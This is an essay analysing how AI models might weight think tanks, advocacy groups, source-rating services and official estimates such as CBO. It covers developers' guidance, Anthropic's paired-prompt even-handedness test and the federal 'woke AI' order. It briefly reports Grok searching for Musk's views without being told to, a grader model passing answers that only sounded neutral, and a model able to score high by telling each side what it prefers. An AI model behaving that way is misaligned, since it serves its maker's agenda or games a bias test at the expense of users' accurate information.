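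Wikipedia editors don't treat advocacy as disqualifying. They rate Amnesty International as generally reliable for facts, and also the SPLC, a civil rights group that tracks extremism, on its main subject, even though they describe the SPLC in the perennial sources list as "a biased and opinionated source". The list's entries for Cato and the Center for Economic and Policy Research, an economic think tank on the left, are harder to defend as rulings on reliability. Neither entry mentions a factual error, and editors note that subject-matter experts regularly write the Center's articles and that reliable sources often cite them. Most editors want both organizations' claims attributed because they consider the organizations biased, so this is a discount for ideology, though a mild and evenly applied one.

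Wikipedia's rating of Heritage is hard to translate into a probability of error, because editors deprecate a source when they doubt its accuracy but blacklist it to prevent abuse. In January 2025 the Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that Heritage planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors. The entry on the right-wing site Breitbart News also mentions both attacks on editors and the site's published falsehoods. Editors have good reason to protect themselves, but an assistant that copied the blacklist would be treating a threat to them as evidence about Heritage's statistics.

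Ratings also go out of date. The Cato entry rests on discussions that ended in 2015. On the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, an editor complained that some entries had not been discussed for five or ten years and that others reflected the views of only a few people. Editors can update the ratings, though. The technology site CNET has separate ratings for three periods, because its standards fell after a marketing company bought it in 2020 and again when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

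The SPLC may need another look too. Rice (2026) reported that a grand jury returned a new indictment against it in June 2026, which some political groups applauded and others condemned (*Advocates applaud, condemn SPLC wire fraud charges*). In October, Cathell (2026) reported in the conservative Washington Examiner that major companies had stopped using the SPLC's list to vet charities (*Companies scrap SPLC's 'hate groups' corporate-giving screening tool*). Neither event shows that the SPLC's research is inaccurate, since an indictment isn't a verdict and companies may drop a list simply because it has become controversial.

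### Commercial ratings

An assistant could also use ratings from companies that score sources, but these companies don't measure the same things. Media Bias Fact Check's *American Enterprise Institute*, updated in August 2026, gives AEI a bias rating of Right and a factual rating of Mixed. AllSides gives it the milder Lean Right, but had low or initial confidence in that rating as of June 2026. Further down the same AllSides page, apparently older text still gives AEI's rating as "far right".

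AllSides rates only bias, so an assistant checking how often AEI is wrong has to rely on Media Bias Fact Check. Media Bias Fact Check bases its Mixed rating of AEI on climate change, where it says AEI plays down the scientific consensus, though it also says AEI's articles "generally source properly". If the criticism is fair, it justifies discounting AEI's climate claims, but a single grade for the whole institute extends that discount to its work on taxes and schools. Media Bias Fact Check relies on SourceWatch for its account of AEI's fossil fuel donors, and Wikipedia's editors consider SourceWatch generally unreliable because it is an open wiki.

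The raters also disagree about Cato. Media Bias Fact Check's *Cato Institute* rates it Right-Center, with High factual reporting. Ad Fontes Media's *Cato Institute Bias and Reliability* puts it in the middle, with a bias score of 5.35 on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and a reliability score of 41.32 out of 64, where anything above 36 is generally good. Both companies consider Cato dependable, while Wikipedia's editors reached no consensus. The editors also rate Ad Fontes itself as generally unreliable and have no consensus on AllSides, partly because it draws on user opinions.

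None of these scores measures how far off a typical figure is, so an assistant can't use them to correct an estimate. At most, they could help it decide which figures to check first.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its assistant. It lists advice on how to weight search results of differing reliability as one kind of specific guidance the company may provide. The constitution itself doesn't rate any organizations.

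Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every case. Judgment suits a problem in which the ADL can deserve three different ratings. But they concede that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Those advantages matter here, because outsiders could read and criticize a written rule for discounting think tanks. If an assistant relies on unstated judgment instead, they can discover a political lean only by testing it.

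xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did write an instruction down. In July 2025 it told its Grok model to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the instructions for Grok 4 combined a similar warning about subjective media sources with a request for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. The warning is about viewpoints, so read literally it doesn't apply to a job-loss estimate. It also covers the media as a whole, whatever the record of the individual outlet.

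Giving one group of sources less weight gives all others relatively more, and the instruction didn't specify what those other sources should be. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions on immigration, abortion and the First Amendment without being instructed to.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the newspaper's test of Grok under successive instructions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, while its answers on social topics still leaned left. The test can't isolate the effect of telling Grok to distrust the media, because xAI had also told it to be "politically incorrect" that month. The wording of the instructions is also hard to audit. xAI publishes its prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison found that it updated them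 by hand and that the published versions had never included a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

### When an advocate has the best data

The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, surveyed abortion providers across the United States and counted 930,160 abortions in 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, reported 620,327 for the same year. States report to the CDC voluntarily, and California, Maryland and New Hampshire sent no numbers.

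An assistant that cut Guttmacher's count by a third because of its politics would get about 620,000. This would match the CDC's count almost exactly and look like confirmation, but both numbers would be far too low. It also isn't clear which way an abortion-rights group would want to slant a national count, since a high number shows that many women rely on abortion and a low one could suggest that contraception is working. National Right to Life, which opposes abortion, uses Guttmacher's counts in its own totals. There is more reason for caution with Guttmacher's claims about the effects of abortion laws, because it has a clear position on them and more freedom in choosing a method.

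The Heritage Foundation, which favors stricter voting rules, keeps a database of proven election fraud cases. In 2017, the Brennan Center for Justice, which opposes many of those rules, reviewed the nearly 1,100 cases then in the database, which spanned several decades. It found only 10 cases of voter impersonation at the polls and 41 involving noncitizens. The Brennan Center largely accepted the cases and argued that they showed how rare fraud is.

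Discounting the number of cases in Heritage's database would make little sense, because most of them can be looked up in court records. The slant, if there is any, is in the suggestion that a long list means fraud is common, which the database can't show without the number of votes cast. The database may even be better evidence for Heritage's critics. An organization that wants to show that fraud is a serious problem has reason to include every case it can find, so a small total in some category is somewhat like an admission against interest, though weaker, because Heritage calls the database a sample and undetected fraud never gets to court. An assistant that followed Wikipedia's blacklist would lose a source that both sides of the dispute use.

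In both cases, the right discount depends on the kind of claim. A count that others can verify needs little or no discount, even if it comes from an organization whose forecasts and causal claims need a large one.

### Whose politics are in the ratings?

The most serious objection to discounting is that the people who rate the organizations have political views too. According to The Week's *Wikipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger says the site's source list "blatantly favors left-leaning media" because editors accept MSNBC and largely bar Fox News and the New York Post. Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, calls the list an "effective blacklist of right-leaning outlets". Olohan writes for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that has an interest in making this charge because it campaigns against what it sees as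 liberal media bias.

Editors have also rated the left-wing Daily Kos as generally unreliable and deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. This shows that they don't exempt the left, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If more sources on the right get bad ratings, it could be because those sources make more errors, because editors are quicker to notice their errors, or both. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson studied how Wikipedia's rules developed and found that editors had taken sides against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The editors on the losing side, whom he describes as also more supportive of conservatism, grew discontented, and some of them left. Even if the original decisions were right, later ratings come from a narrower group.

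Choosing a different set of sources doesn't avoid the problem. xAI runs a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis by two Cornell Tech researchers, who found that 6 percent of Grokipedia's citations, about 2.6 million, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors class as deprecated or generally unreliable. These include 34 citations of InfoWars, a conspiracy site, and 42 of Stormfront, a white nationalist forum. Wikipedia's editors have also deprecated Grokipedia. Few people of any politics would want an assistant to give Stormfront the same weight as a statistical agency, so an assistant has to rate sources somehow.

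The objection is strong against discounts for ideology and single grades for whole organizations, because a rater's opinion can decide the result. It is weaker against a record of how an organization's forecasts compared with later official counts. Raters could still choose the forecasts unfairly, but a critic could repeat the comparison with different ones.

For an organization without such a record, an assistant could skip the rating, assume that any advocacy organization's figure may be slanted in an unknown direction, and give it less weight. In the earlier example, suppose the assistant subtracts nothing from the institute's figure but allows for slant with a standard deviation of 2 million in either direction. The weight on that figure falls to one sixth, and the estimate comes to about 1.7 million jobs, close to the 1.8 million based on the full record. How close the two estimates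 are depends on the numbers chosen, but the rule treats left and right identically and needs no list of approved organizations. The drawback is that a careful organization gets the same discount as a careless one until somebody checks its work.

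## The case for presenting opposing organizations side by side

An assistant that shows the user both sides' figures doesn't have to rate the organizations at all. The Employment Policies Institute and the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute, for example, each have a strong reason to look for the weakest step in the other's model. Supporters of this approach think the rivalry uncovers more than an assistant's guess about either institute's slant would. Many of them also think AI companies shouldn't pick winners in political disputes. The first claim is about how to find the truth and the second is about fairness, and the evidence for them is quite different.

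### Competition between interested parties

Common-law courts rely on partisans for evidence. Each side's lawyer presents only what helps their client, and the judge or jury hears both sides. Economists have worked out when a procedure like this reveals the truth.

The simplest case has only one interested party. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a seller who can stay silent about a product but can't lie about it. Suppose a restaurant association knows what share of a city's restaurants closed after a wage increase, and that share is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 10. The association wants readers to think the share is high. It can publish the figure or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false figure because anyone can count the restaurants.

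If the association publishes no figure, a reader might guess 5 percent. An association that wants the figure to look high would then publish anything from 6 percent up and withhold anything lower. But a reader who realizes this will take silence to mean a figure between 0 and 5 percent, or 2.5 on average. An association with a figure of 3, 4 or 5 percent then does better by publishing it. The same reasoning repeats until silence can only mean zero. One biased source is therefore enough to reveal everything, provided the reader assumes the worst about whatever it leaves out.

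But that reader needs to know that the association has a count, which way it leans, and what it would do in each case. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered readers who don't know these things in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a restaurant workers' union, which wants the number to look low, has the same count, and the reader naively guesses 5 whenever nobody speaks. The association publishes the true figure if it is 8, and the union publishes it if it is 3. Either way, the reader gets the right answer without being skeptical or knowing who wants what.

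This works when, for every mistaken conclusion the reader might reach, at least one informed party would prefer the correct conclusion and can prove it. Having two parties isn't enough, since two industries fighting over how to divide a subsidy could both keep quiet about evidence that the subsidy achieves nothing. In cases like that, Milgrom and Roberts find that a naive reader can still go wrong and that competition has to be combined with skepticism.

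### Why opposed advocates may gather more evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence already exists and the parties only choose whether to reveal it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would collect it. In their model, a decision-maker can expand a policy, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding and separate evidence for cutting. Searching for either kind costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$. If only one kind is found, the policy moves in that direction, and if both kinds or neither are found, it stays as it is. The decision-maker can't observe search effort, so the searchers' pay can depend only on the decision.

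Suppose first that one neutral investigator is supposed to do both searches and gets a fee $w$ if the policy changes. (A fee for leaving the policy alone would reward doing nothing.) One search leads to a change with probability $x$, and two searches with probability $2x(1-x)$. The second search is therefore worth doing only if

$$w\,[2x(1-x)-x] = w\,x(1-2x) \geq K$$

An investigator who has found a case for expansion may lose the fee by also finding the case for cuts. If $x$ is one half or more, no fee is large enough to get the investigator to do both searches.

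Now hire two advocates, and pay each one only if the policy moves in that advocate's direction. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the rival finds none, so searching is worthwhile if

$$w\,x(1-x) \geq K$$

With a search cost of $1,000 and $x = 0.4$, the neutral investigator's fee has to be at least $12,500, and the decision-maker expects to pay $6,000. Each advocate's fee has to be only about $4,167, and the decision-maker expects to pay the two a total of $2,000, a third as much for the same evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same tradition, allows contracts that pay for the information itself as well as for the decision, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

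The comparison is somewhat unfair to real neutral investigators. A government statistician or university economist draws a salary and has a professional reputation to protect, and neither the salary nor the reputation depends on whether a policy changes. Also, no single decision-maker hires both EPIs. The model is better read as explaining why a country with well-funded institutes on both sides of a question is likely to have more evidence about it. An assistant uses that evidence after others have gathered it, so the model is a good argument for reading what both sides have found, but a weaker one for reprinting their headline figures.

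### Do think tanks meet the conditions?

The two arguments hold only if readers can verify the evidence, the parties have opposing interests, and their resources are comparable. A union that can't afford to count restaurants won't supply the count that the association leaves out. In the hiring model, if only one side can pay for a search, the policy shifts in that side's favor whenever the search succeeds, however strong the unexamined case against it.

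The Economic Policy Institute and the Employment Policies Institute take opposing sides on the minimum wage, and each has the staff to build a model. Nobody can yet check a forecast of what a $25 minimum wage would do in the 2030s, so either institute could publish a convenient one without an immediate risk of being proved wrong. But if an institute publishes its forecast's inputs, such as the number of workers affected and the assumed job loss for each percentage point of wage increase, its rival can examine them.

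The Economic Policy Institute offers a phrase about job losses where its rival offers a number. A very skeptical reader applying Milgrom's reasoning might infer that the institute's own number is embarrassing, but this works only if the institute has one. It may not have calculated a number, since it argues that job loss is the wrong test of the policy. An organization's silence is much weaker evidence when it might not know the answer than when it certainly does.

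### The argument from neutrality

AI developers mostly defend balance as a way to respect users' autonomy. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant never to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. On this view, a person's autonomy includes forming their own opinions, and an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". An assistant that showed only the figure it thought best would be making up the mind of everyone who asked it about a political question.

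On topics with several perspectives, the Model Spec tells the assistant to describe the significant ones, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On factual questions, it favors the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, it warns against "false neutrality".

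These instructions don't fit contested policy facts well. How many jobs a wage law would eliminate is a factual question, but it usually comes up inside a political one. OpenAI's own example of a good answer about raising taxes on the wealthy covers the arguments about raising revenue and discouraging investment but contains no figures or sources, so it gives little guidance for cases where two institutes publish incompatible estimates. How widely a claim is accepted can also differ from how well the evidence supports it, since half the country may believe a claim that has very little evidence behind it.

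Anthropic has a similar aim, which it calls even-handedness. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that an assistant that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. Anthropic wants Claude to stay factually accurate, to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize, and to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". It rewards these traits during training and also asks for them in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation.

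It also built a test. Each item is a pair of requests on one topic from opposite political positions, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. There are 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. An automated grader, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025 the scores were:

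| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic was testing its own products with its own grader while, as Fortune (2025) noted, the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic published the test, and the results put two competitors ahead of it. When Anthropic tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's grader on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. The two graders disagreed mostly over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

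Later Claude models have stayed near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used the same 1,350 pairs. In October 2026 the company reported 99 percent for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, complained in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that the announcement didn't say how many pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of the models, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99 percent from 95.

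A model can score very well on this test without showing any user both sides, because the test compares two answers that would normally go to two different people. The model could give every progressive the Economic Policy Institute's numbers and every conservative the Employment Policies Institute's. A separate measure recorded how often a single answer acknowledged opposing views, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in 46 percent of responses. In many of the prompts, users asked for one-sided writing, such as a persuasive essay, so a low figure is partly what they wanted.

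The grading criteria also include similar strength of evidence on each side, but none covers whether the evidence is real. If the research on a question strongly favors one side, a model that reports this to both users risks a lower score than one that gives each user an equally impressive study supporting their side.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lets US federal agencies procure only language models developed under two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to prioritize accuracy and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order argues that ideological agendas built into a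 model distort the quality and accuracy of its output, and that the government shouldn't buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to such agendas. It names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and all its examples of bias are ones that conservatives had complained about, but the two principles would apply equally to a model slanted to the right.

The White House budget office (OMB) followed with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must include contract terms on complying with the principles in any solicitation or order for a language model issued after December 11, 2025, the date of the guidance. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies to match, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies may also ask vendors how a model responds when reliable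 information is contradictory, whether the product can cite its sources, and how it scored on bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. A test similar to Anthropic's may therefore now help a company win federal business. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Neither document tells a model to quote opposing think tanks. The truth-seeking principle seems to favor presenting two conflicting estimates side by side when both are credible, and to oppose it when only one is. The neutrality principle probably applies more to discounting a source than to quoting opposing ones. A hidden instruction to trust the Heritage Foundation less than the Center for American Progress, or the reverse, looks like an encoded partisan judgment. A published rule might satisfy the order, since vendors can comply by disclosing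 their system prompts and specifications.

### What users perceive as neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on a majority of the questions, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

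This is good evidence that a developer can make answers look fairer with a short instruction, and that people on the right especially value it. The models are old, so the ranking of companies may well have changed. More importantly, the respondents judged slant, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. An assistant can look more neutral by adding a missing counterargument, which makes the answer better, or by dropping a well-supported figure that one party dislikes, which makes it worse. Ratings of perceived slant don't show which of these happened.

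### False balance

Presenting one organization from each side makes a question look evenly split even when the evidence is lopsided. Koehler (2016) tested this effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing the issues on which experts agreed from the ones on which they didn't. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on the issues with a strong consensus.

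Two quotations had this effect on readers who could see the correct tally. Dixon and Clarke (2013) found something similar for vaccines in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*. People who read a news article giving both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines are safe, and more likely to believe that experts were divided, than people who read that there was no link.

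Defenders of balance can fairly reply that an assistant may present both claims and still say which has better support. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) found that telling readers of articles about climate change where the weight of evidence lay reduced the harm done by false balance. Koehler's result suggests that the wording matters, because his readers already had one such statement, a bare count. An assistant would probably do better to open with a plain verdict ("most studies find small losses") and then bring in the dissenting organization than to present two matching paragraphs with a tally.

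Under this reply, however, the assistant must judge the evidence to say which side has better support, and much of the appeal of balancing was that it avoided that judgment. Someone who objects to an AI company deciding which think tank to believe won't be much happier with the company deciding how much of the paragraph each one gets.

These experiments also mostly concern questions on which experts largely agree. But economists disagree about California's $20 fast-food wage, so an assistant that cites both the job losses that Clemens and colleagues estimated and the Berkeley study that found none describes the research accurately. A confident single answer to that question would mislead more than a balanced one.

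### Which two organizations?

An assistant that presents one figure from each side still has to choose the sides and their representatives. Suppose five institutes estimate the jobs lost under a bill at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.3 and 5 million. Pairing 0 with 5 million suggests a much larger dispute than pairing 0.2 million with 1.3 million, though both pairs could be called balanced. A user who takes the midpoint would get 2.5 million from the first pair and 0.75 million from the second.

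Some disputes have more than two sides. On immigration, the libertarian Cato Institute and an institute that wants lower immigration may both be on the right, so a left-right pair could leave out the argument between them. Organizations may also measure different things. Pairing two of the mass-shooting databases, for example, would show the user a disagreement almost entirely about definitions.

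A fixed rule could limit the arbitrariness. An assistant might include only organizations that made their own estimate of the same quantity under the same bill, and report how many there are, the middle estimate, and which organizations gave the lowest and highest. In the example, it would say that four of five estimates are 1.3 million or less, which neither pair shows. But no rule completely removes the choice of which organizations to include. The Model Spec's phrase "significant views" leaves that choice open, as did xAI's instruction to find sources representing "all parties and stakeholders". Balancing is therefore less neutral than it looks, but discounting requires a similar choice, so this objection doesn't favor one policy over the other by much.

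### When every study is real

The hardest objection is that an organization can mislead through selective reporting, without making any false statement that a rival could expose. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) modeled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, with the tobacco industry's campaign in mind. In their model, scientists compare an established option with a new one that is in fact slightly better. They run studies, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs. Some studies favor the worse option by chance. Policymakers run no studies, and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist.

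The propagandist uses real results. It either passes on only the scientists' results that favor the old option, or runs its own studies and publishes only those that favor it. Either method can leave policymakers confident in a false conclusion while the scientists settle on the truth, even though the policymakers update correctly on everything they see. Both methods work best when the difference between the options is small and the studies are small.

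Suppose a job-training program either helps or harms, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. Each study matches 10 trainees with 10 similar people who had no training. A trainee does better than their match 60 percent of the time if the program helps and 40 percent of the time if it harms. The odds that the program helps therefore rise by a factor of 1.5 with each pair in which the trainee does better, and fall by the same factor with each pair in which the trainee does worse.

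The program does help, and researchers run 20 studies. Trainees are ahead in six or more pairs in 13 studies, four studies are ties, and three are unfavorable, with trainees ahead in 4, 4 and 3 pairs. This is close to what chance would produce. Over all 200 pairs, trainees are ahead in 120.

A campaign group that wants to end the program sends the reader only the three unfavorable studies. They contain 11 successes and 19 failures, so the odds fall by a factor of $1.5^{8}$, or about 26. What the reader should believe depends on what else arrives:

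| What the reader has | Odds that the program helps | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 11 million to 1 | almost 1 |
| The opponent's three studies | 1 to 26 | 0.04 |
| One typical study from each side (6 of 10 and 4 of 10) | even | 0.50 |
| The opponent's three and one typical study from a poorly funded supporter | 1 to 11 | 0.08 |
| Every study that either side likes | 11 million to 1 | almost 1 |

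The third row shows the usual balanced answer. This is much better than hearing only from the opponent, but it leaves the reader's belief unchanged even though the full evidence is overwhelming. Weatherall and colleagues similarly conclude that journalists who try to be fair by reporting results from both sides can have the same effect on public belief as an industry campaign.

The last row is the best case for balancing. Two biased groups, each releasing everything that suits it and nothing else, together reveal everything except the ties, which don't affect the odds. This repeats Milgrom and Roberts's result and depends on the same conditions. But in the fourth row, where the supporter can afford to find and publicize only one study, the reader remains badly misled.

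A skeptical reader could judge the program well even from the opponent's mailing alone, if the reader knew that 20 studies exist and that the group would have sent every unfavorable one. If the program did harm, about 13 of the 20 should have been unfavorable. Only three arrived, which implies that the other 17 were favorable and puts the odds that the program helps at about 45,000 to 1. An assistant can sometimes find out how many studies exist by searching, so this kind of inference is more practical for it than for most people.

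When the program helps, a study of 10 pairs comes out unfavorable about 17 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for a study of 100 pairs. On a question with many small studies, an organization on either side will nearly always have a real study to quote, so the user learns very little from seeing both sides cite research. The user would learn much more from knowing what proportion of the research each side leaves out, but neither organization has any reason to mention it.

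## The case for relying on official and nonpartisan estimates

Supporters of official estimates think an assistant should lead with a figure from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) or a statistical agency wherever one exists, and bring in think tanks afterwards. A user who sees only each side's favorite studies needs someone whose job is to read all of them and who gains nothing from the answer. CBO is supposed to fill that role for US federal budget questions. The supporters' case depends on the rules government economists work under and on a record that outsiders can check, so it doesn't require those economists to be more honest than the ones at think tanks.

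### Rules that limit slant

In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, CBO says that it hires without regard to political affiliation, makes no policy recommendations, and is required by law to explain the basis of its cost estimates. The senior member of either party on a committee can request a report, so CBO works for people who may want opposite answers.

CBO also has a rule against selective reporting. It releases all its cost estimates and analytic reports, even if a lawmaker withdraws the request when the work is substantially complete. The exception is the preliminary advice it gives committees while they draft a bill, which stays confidential. A sponsor can try several versions in private and introduce the cheapest, so some published estimates are for bills that their sponsors designed to get a favorable estimate.

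Outsiders can inspect much of CBO's work. In its annual transparency report, CBO (2026) says it released 51 data files in 2025, along with computer code for some of its models, and promises to release more code in 2026.

### What the forecast record shows

CBO publishes its own mistakes, and it does so in a form that separates a consistent lean from random error. In *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Deficit and Debt Projections*, CBO compared its deficit projections since 1984 with the actual deficits, leaving out the effects of later legislation. The average error lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, so it picks up a lean in one direction. The average absolute error ignores direction and gives the typical size of a miss. The root mean square error (RMSE) also measures size but counts large misses more heavily. All the figures are percentages of GDP:

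| Projection | Average error | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget year (starts about six months later) | 0.2 too high | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sixth year | 0.1 too low | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The squared RMSE is the square of the average error, or lean, plus the variance of the random error. For the budget year, the lean contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$ out of $1.3^2 = 1.69$, or about 2 percent. For the sixth year, it contributes less than 1 percent. Correcting CBO's deficit projections for lean would therefore hardly improve them. An assistant would help the user more by giving a range, since a typical budget-year miss of 1 percent of GDP was about $200 billion in 2018.

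A later evaluation by CBO (2024), which runs to 2023, found that the agency has tended to overestimate deficits. CBO's director told Congress that it overestimated the deficit in two-thirds of the years from 1985 to 2022 (Swagel, 2024, *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*). The average error can still be small because the underestimates, though rarer, include some very large ones. CBO underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 percent of GDP, more than three times its usual error.

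People who quote CBO's error rates often confuse the size of the errors with their direction. An article in RealClearMarkets (2026) argues that CBO has "repeatedly underestimated revenue" and so discouraged tax cuts, and it cites an average error of 6 percent. But that figure is an average absolute error, which doesn't show whether the projections were too high or too low. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* reports that revenue projections were too high on average, by 1.2 percent for the budget year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year. The sixth-year error is large enough to matter, and it would make tax cuts look more affordable. The article has a better case for some recent years, since CBO's revenue projections were 10 percent too low for 2022 and 6 percent too low for 2025, but they were 11 percent too high for 2023.

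CBO's economic forecasts have a similar record. CBO (2023) found average errors close to zero for most of its forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, while its forecasts of interest rates and wage growth ran too high. Measured by root mean square error, about two-thirds of its forecasts were more accurate than the administration's and the rest were equally accurate. CBO's forecasts were roughly as accurate as the average of some 50 private forecasters, which is reassuring about slant but also means that CBO isn't unusually good at forecasting.

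### Does CBO favor one party?

These figures don't fully rule out partisan bias. They mostly concern the economy and the budget under existing law, whichever party wrote it. An agency whose estimates were too favorable to Democratic bills and too unfavorable to Republican ones could still have an average error near zero.

The White House called CBO partisan in 2025, after CBO projected that President Trump's tax and spending law would add trillions to the deficit. It cited CBO employees who had donated to Democrats, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a ‘Partisan’ Institution That Can’t Be Trusted*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the Foundation for Government Accountability, a right-of-center think tank, matched employees with voter registration records and concluded that the staff are overwhelmingly Democrats and that CBO's errors have helped Democrats' proposals.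 Holtz-Eakin rejects the charge of partisanship in *Misunderstanding CBO*. He is defending an agency he used to run, but he came to it from a Republican White House and now leads a conservative think tank.

Registration records could suggest which way the staff might err, but not whether they do. Critics have at least one large example. Swagel testified that developments affecting energy tax credits, many of them from the Democrats' 2022 climate law, would add about $400 billion to projected deficits over ten years. The original estimates came from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which CBO relies on for tax bills, and most of the increase came from an emissions rule that the government proposed later.

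The left also has complaints about CBO. The American Prospect (2023), a liberal magazine, objects that CBO assumes federal investment earns half the return of private investment, although a survey of 68 studies found a much higher return. It also says CBO estimated that extra tax enforcement in a Democratic bill would raise more than $100 billion, but couldn't count the money as savings under the scoring rules. Testing whether CBO favors one party would require comparing many of its estimates for each party's bills with what the bills actually cost, because individual examples can't settle the question. That comparison is difficult because Congress keeps changing the laws.

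### Answers to a slightly different question

The problem in the tax enforcement case comes from assumptions that estimators are required to use, and an assistant can easily pass such a problem on to a user. CBO's baseline assumes that current law will generally stay in place, and CBO says that the baseline is not a prediction. For example, CBO (2025) assumes that the cap on deducting state and local taxes will fall from $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029, as current law requires. A user who asks what the deficit will be in 2031 probably wants a forecast that accounts for what Congress is likely to do about the cap.

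CBO followed its rules correctly in its January 2025 projection, but the result was a poor forecast of tariff revenue. The projection used the tariffs in force on January 17, three days before Trump took office, and put that year's customs duties at $76 billion. CBO (2026) reports that they came to $195 billion.

CBO also answers only what Congress asks. The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so a bill that stalls earlier may never get one. Cost estimates cover the federal budget, not employment. In 2019, CBO did estimate how a $15 minimum wage would affect employment. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 3.7 million. That range is more informative than either EPI's headline, but the user asked about $25, and nobody can simply scale up the $15 estimate.

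Official estimates can also be outdated or unavailable. CBO usually finalizes its economic forecast about two months before it publishes the budget projections based on that forecast, and in spring 2022 interest rate forecasts rose during the gap. When Congress is in a hurry, CBO sometimes has no time to publish a cost estimate.

### The firing at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official US jobs and inflation figures. That day's report had shown slow job growth and large downward revisions for the previous two months. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that the numbers were "RIGGED" against him. He also accused McEntarfer of inflating job growth before the 2024 election, citing an overstatement of about 818,000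 jobs. But BLS itself had announced the correction in August 2024, more than two months before the vote.

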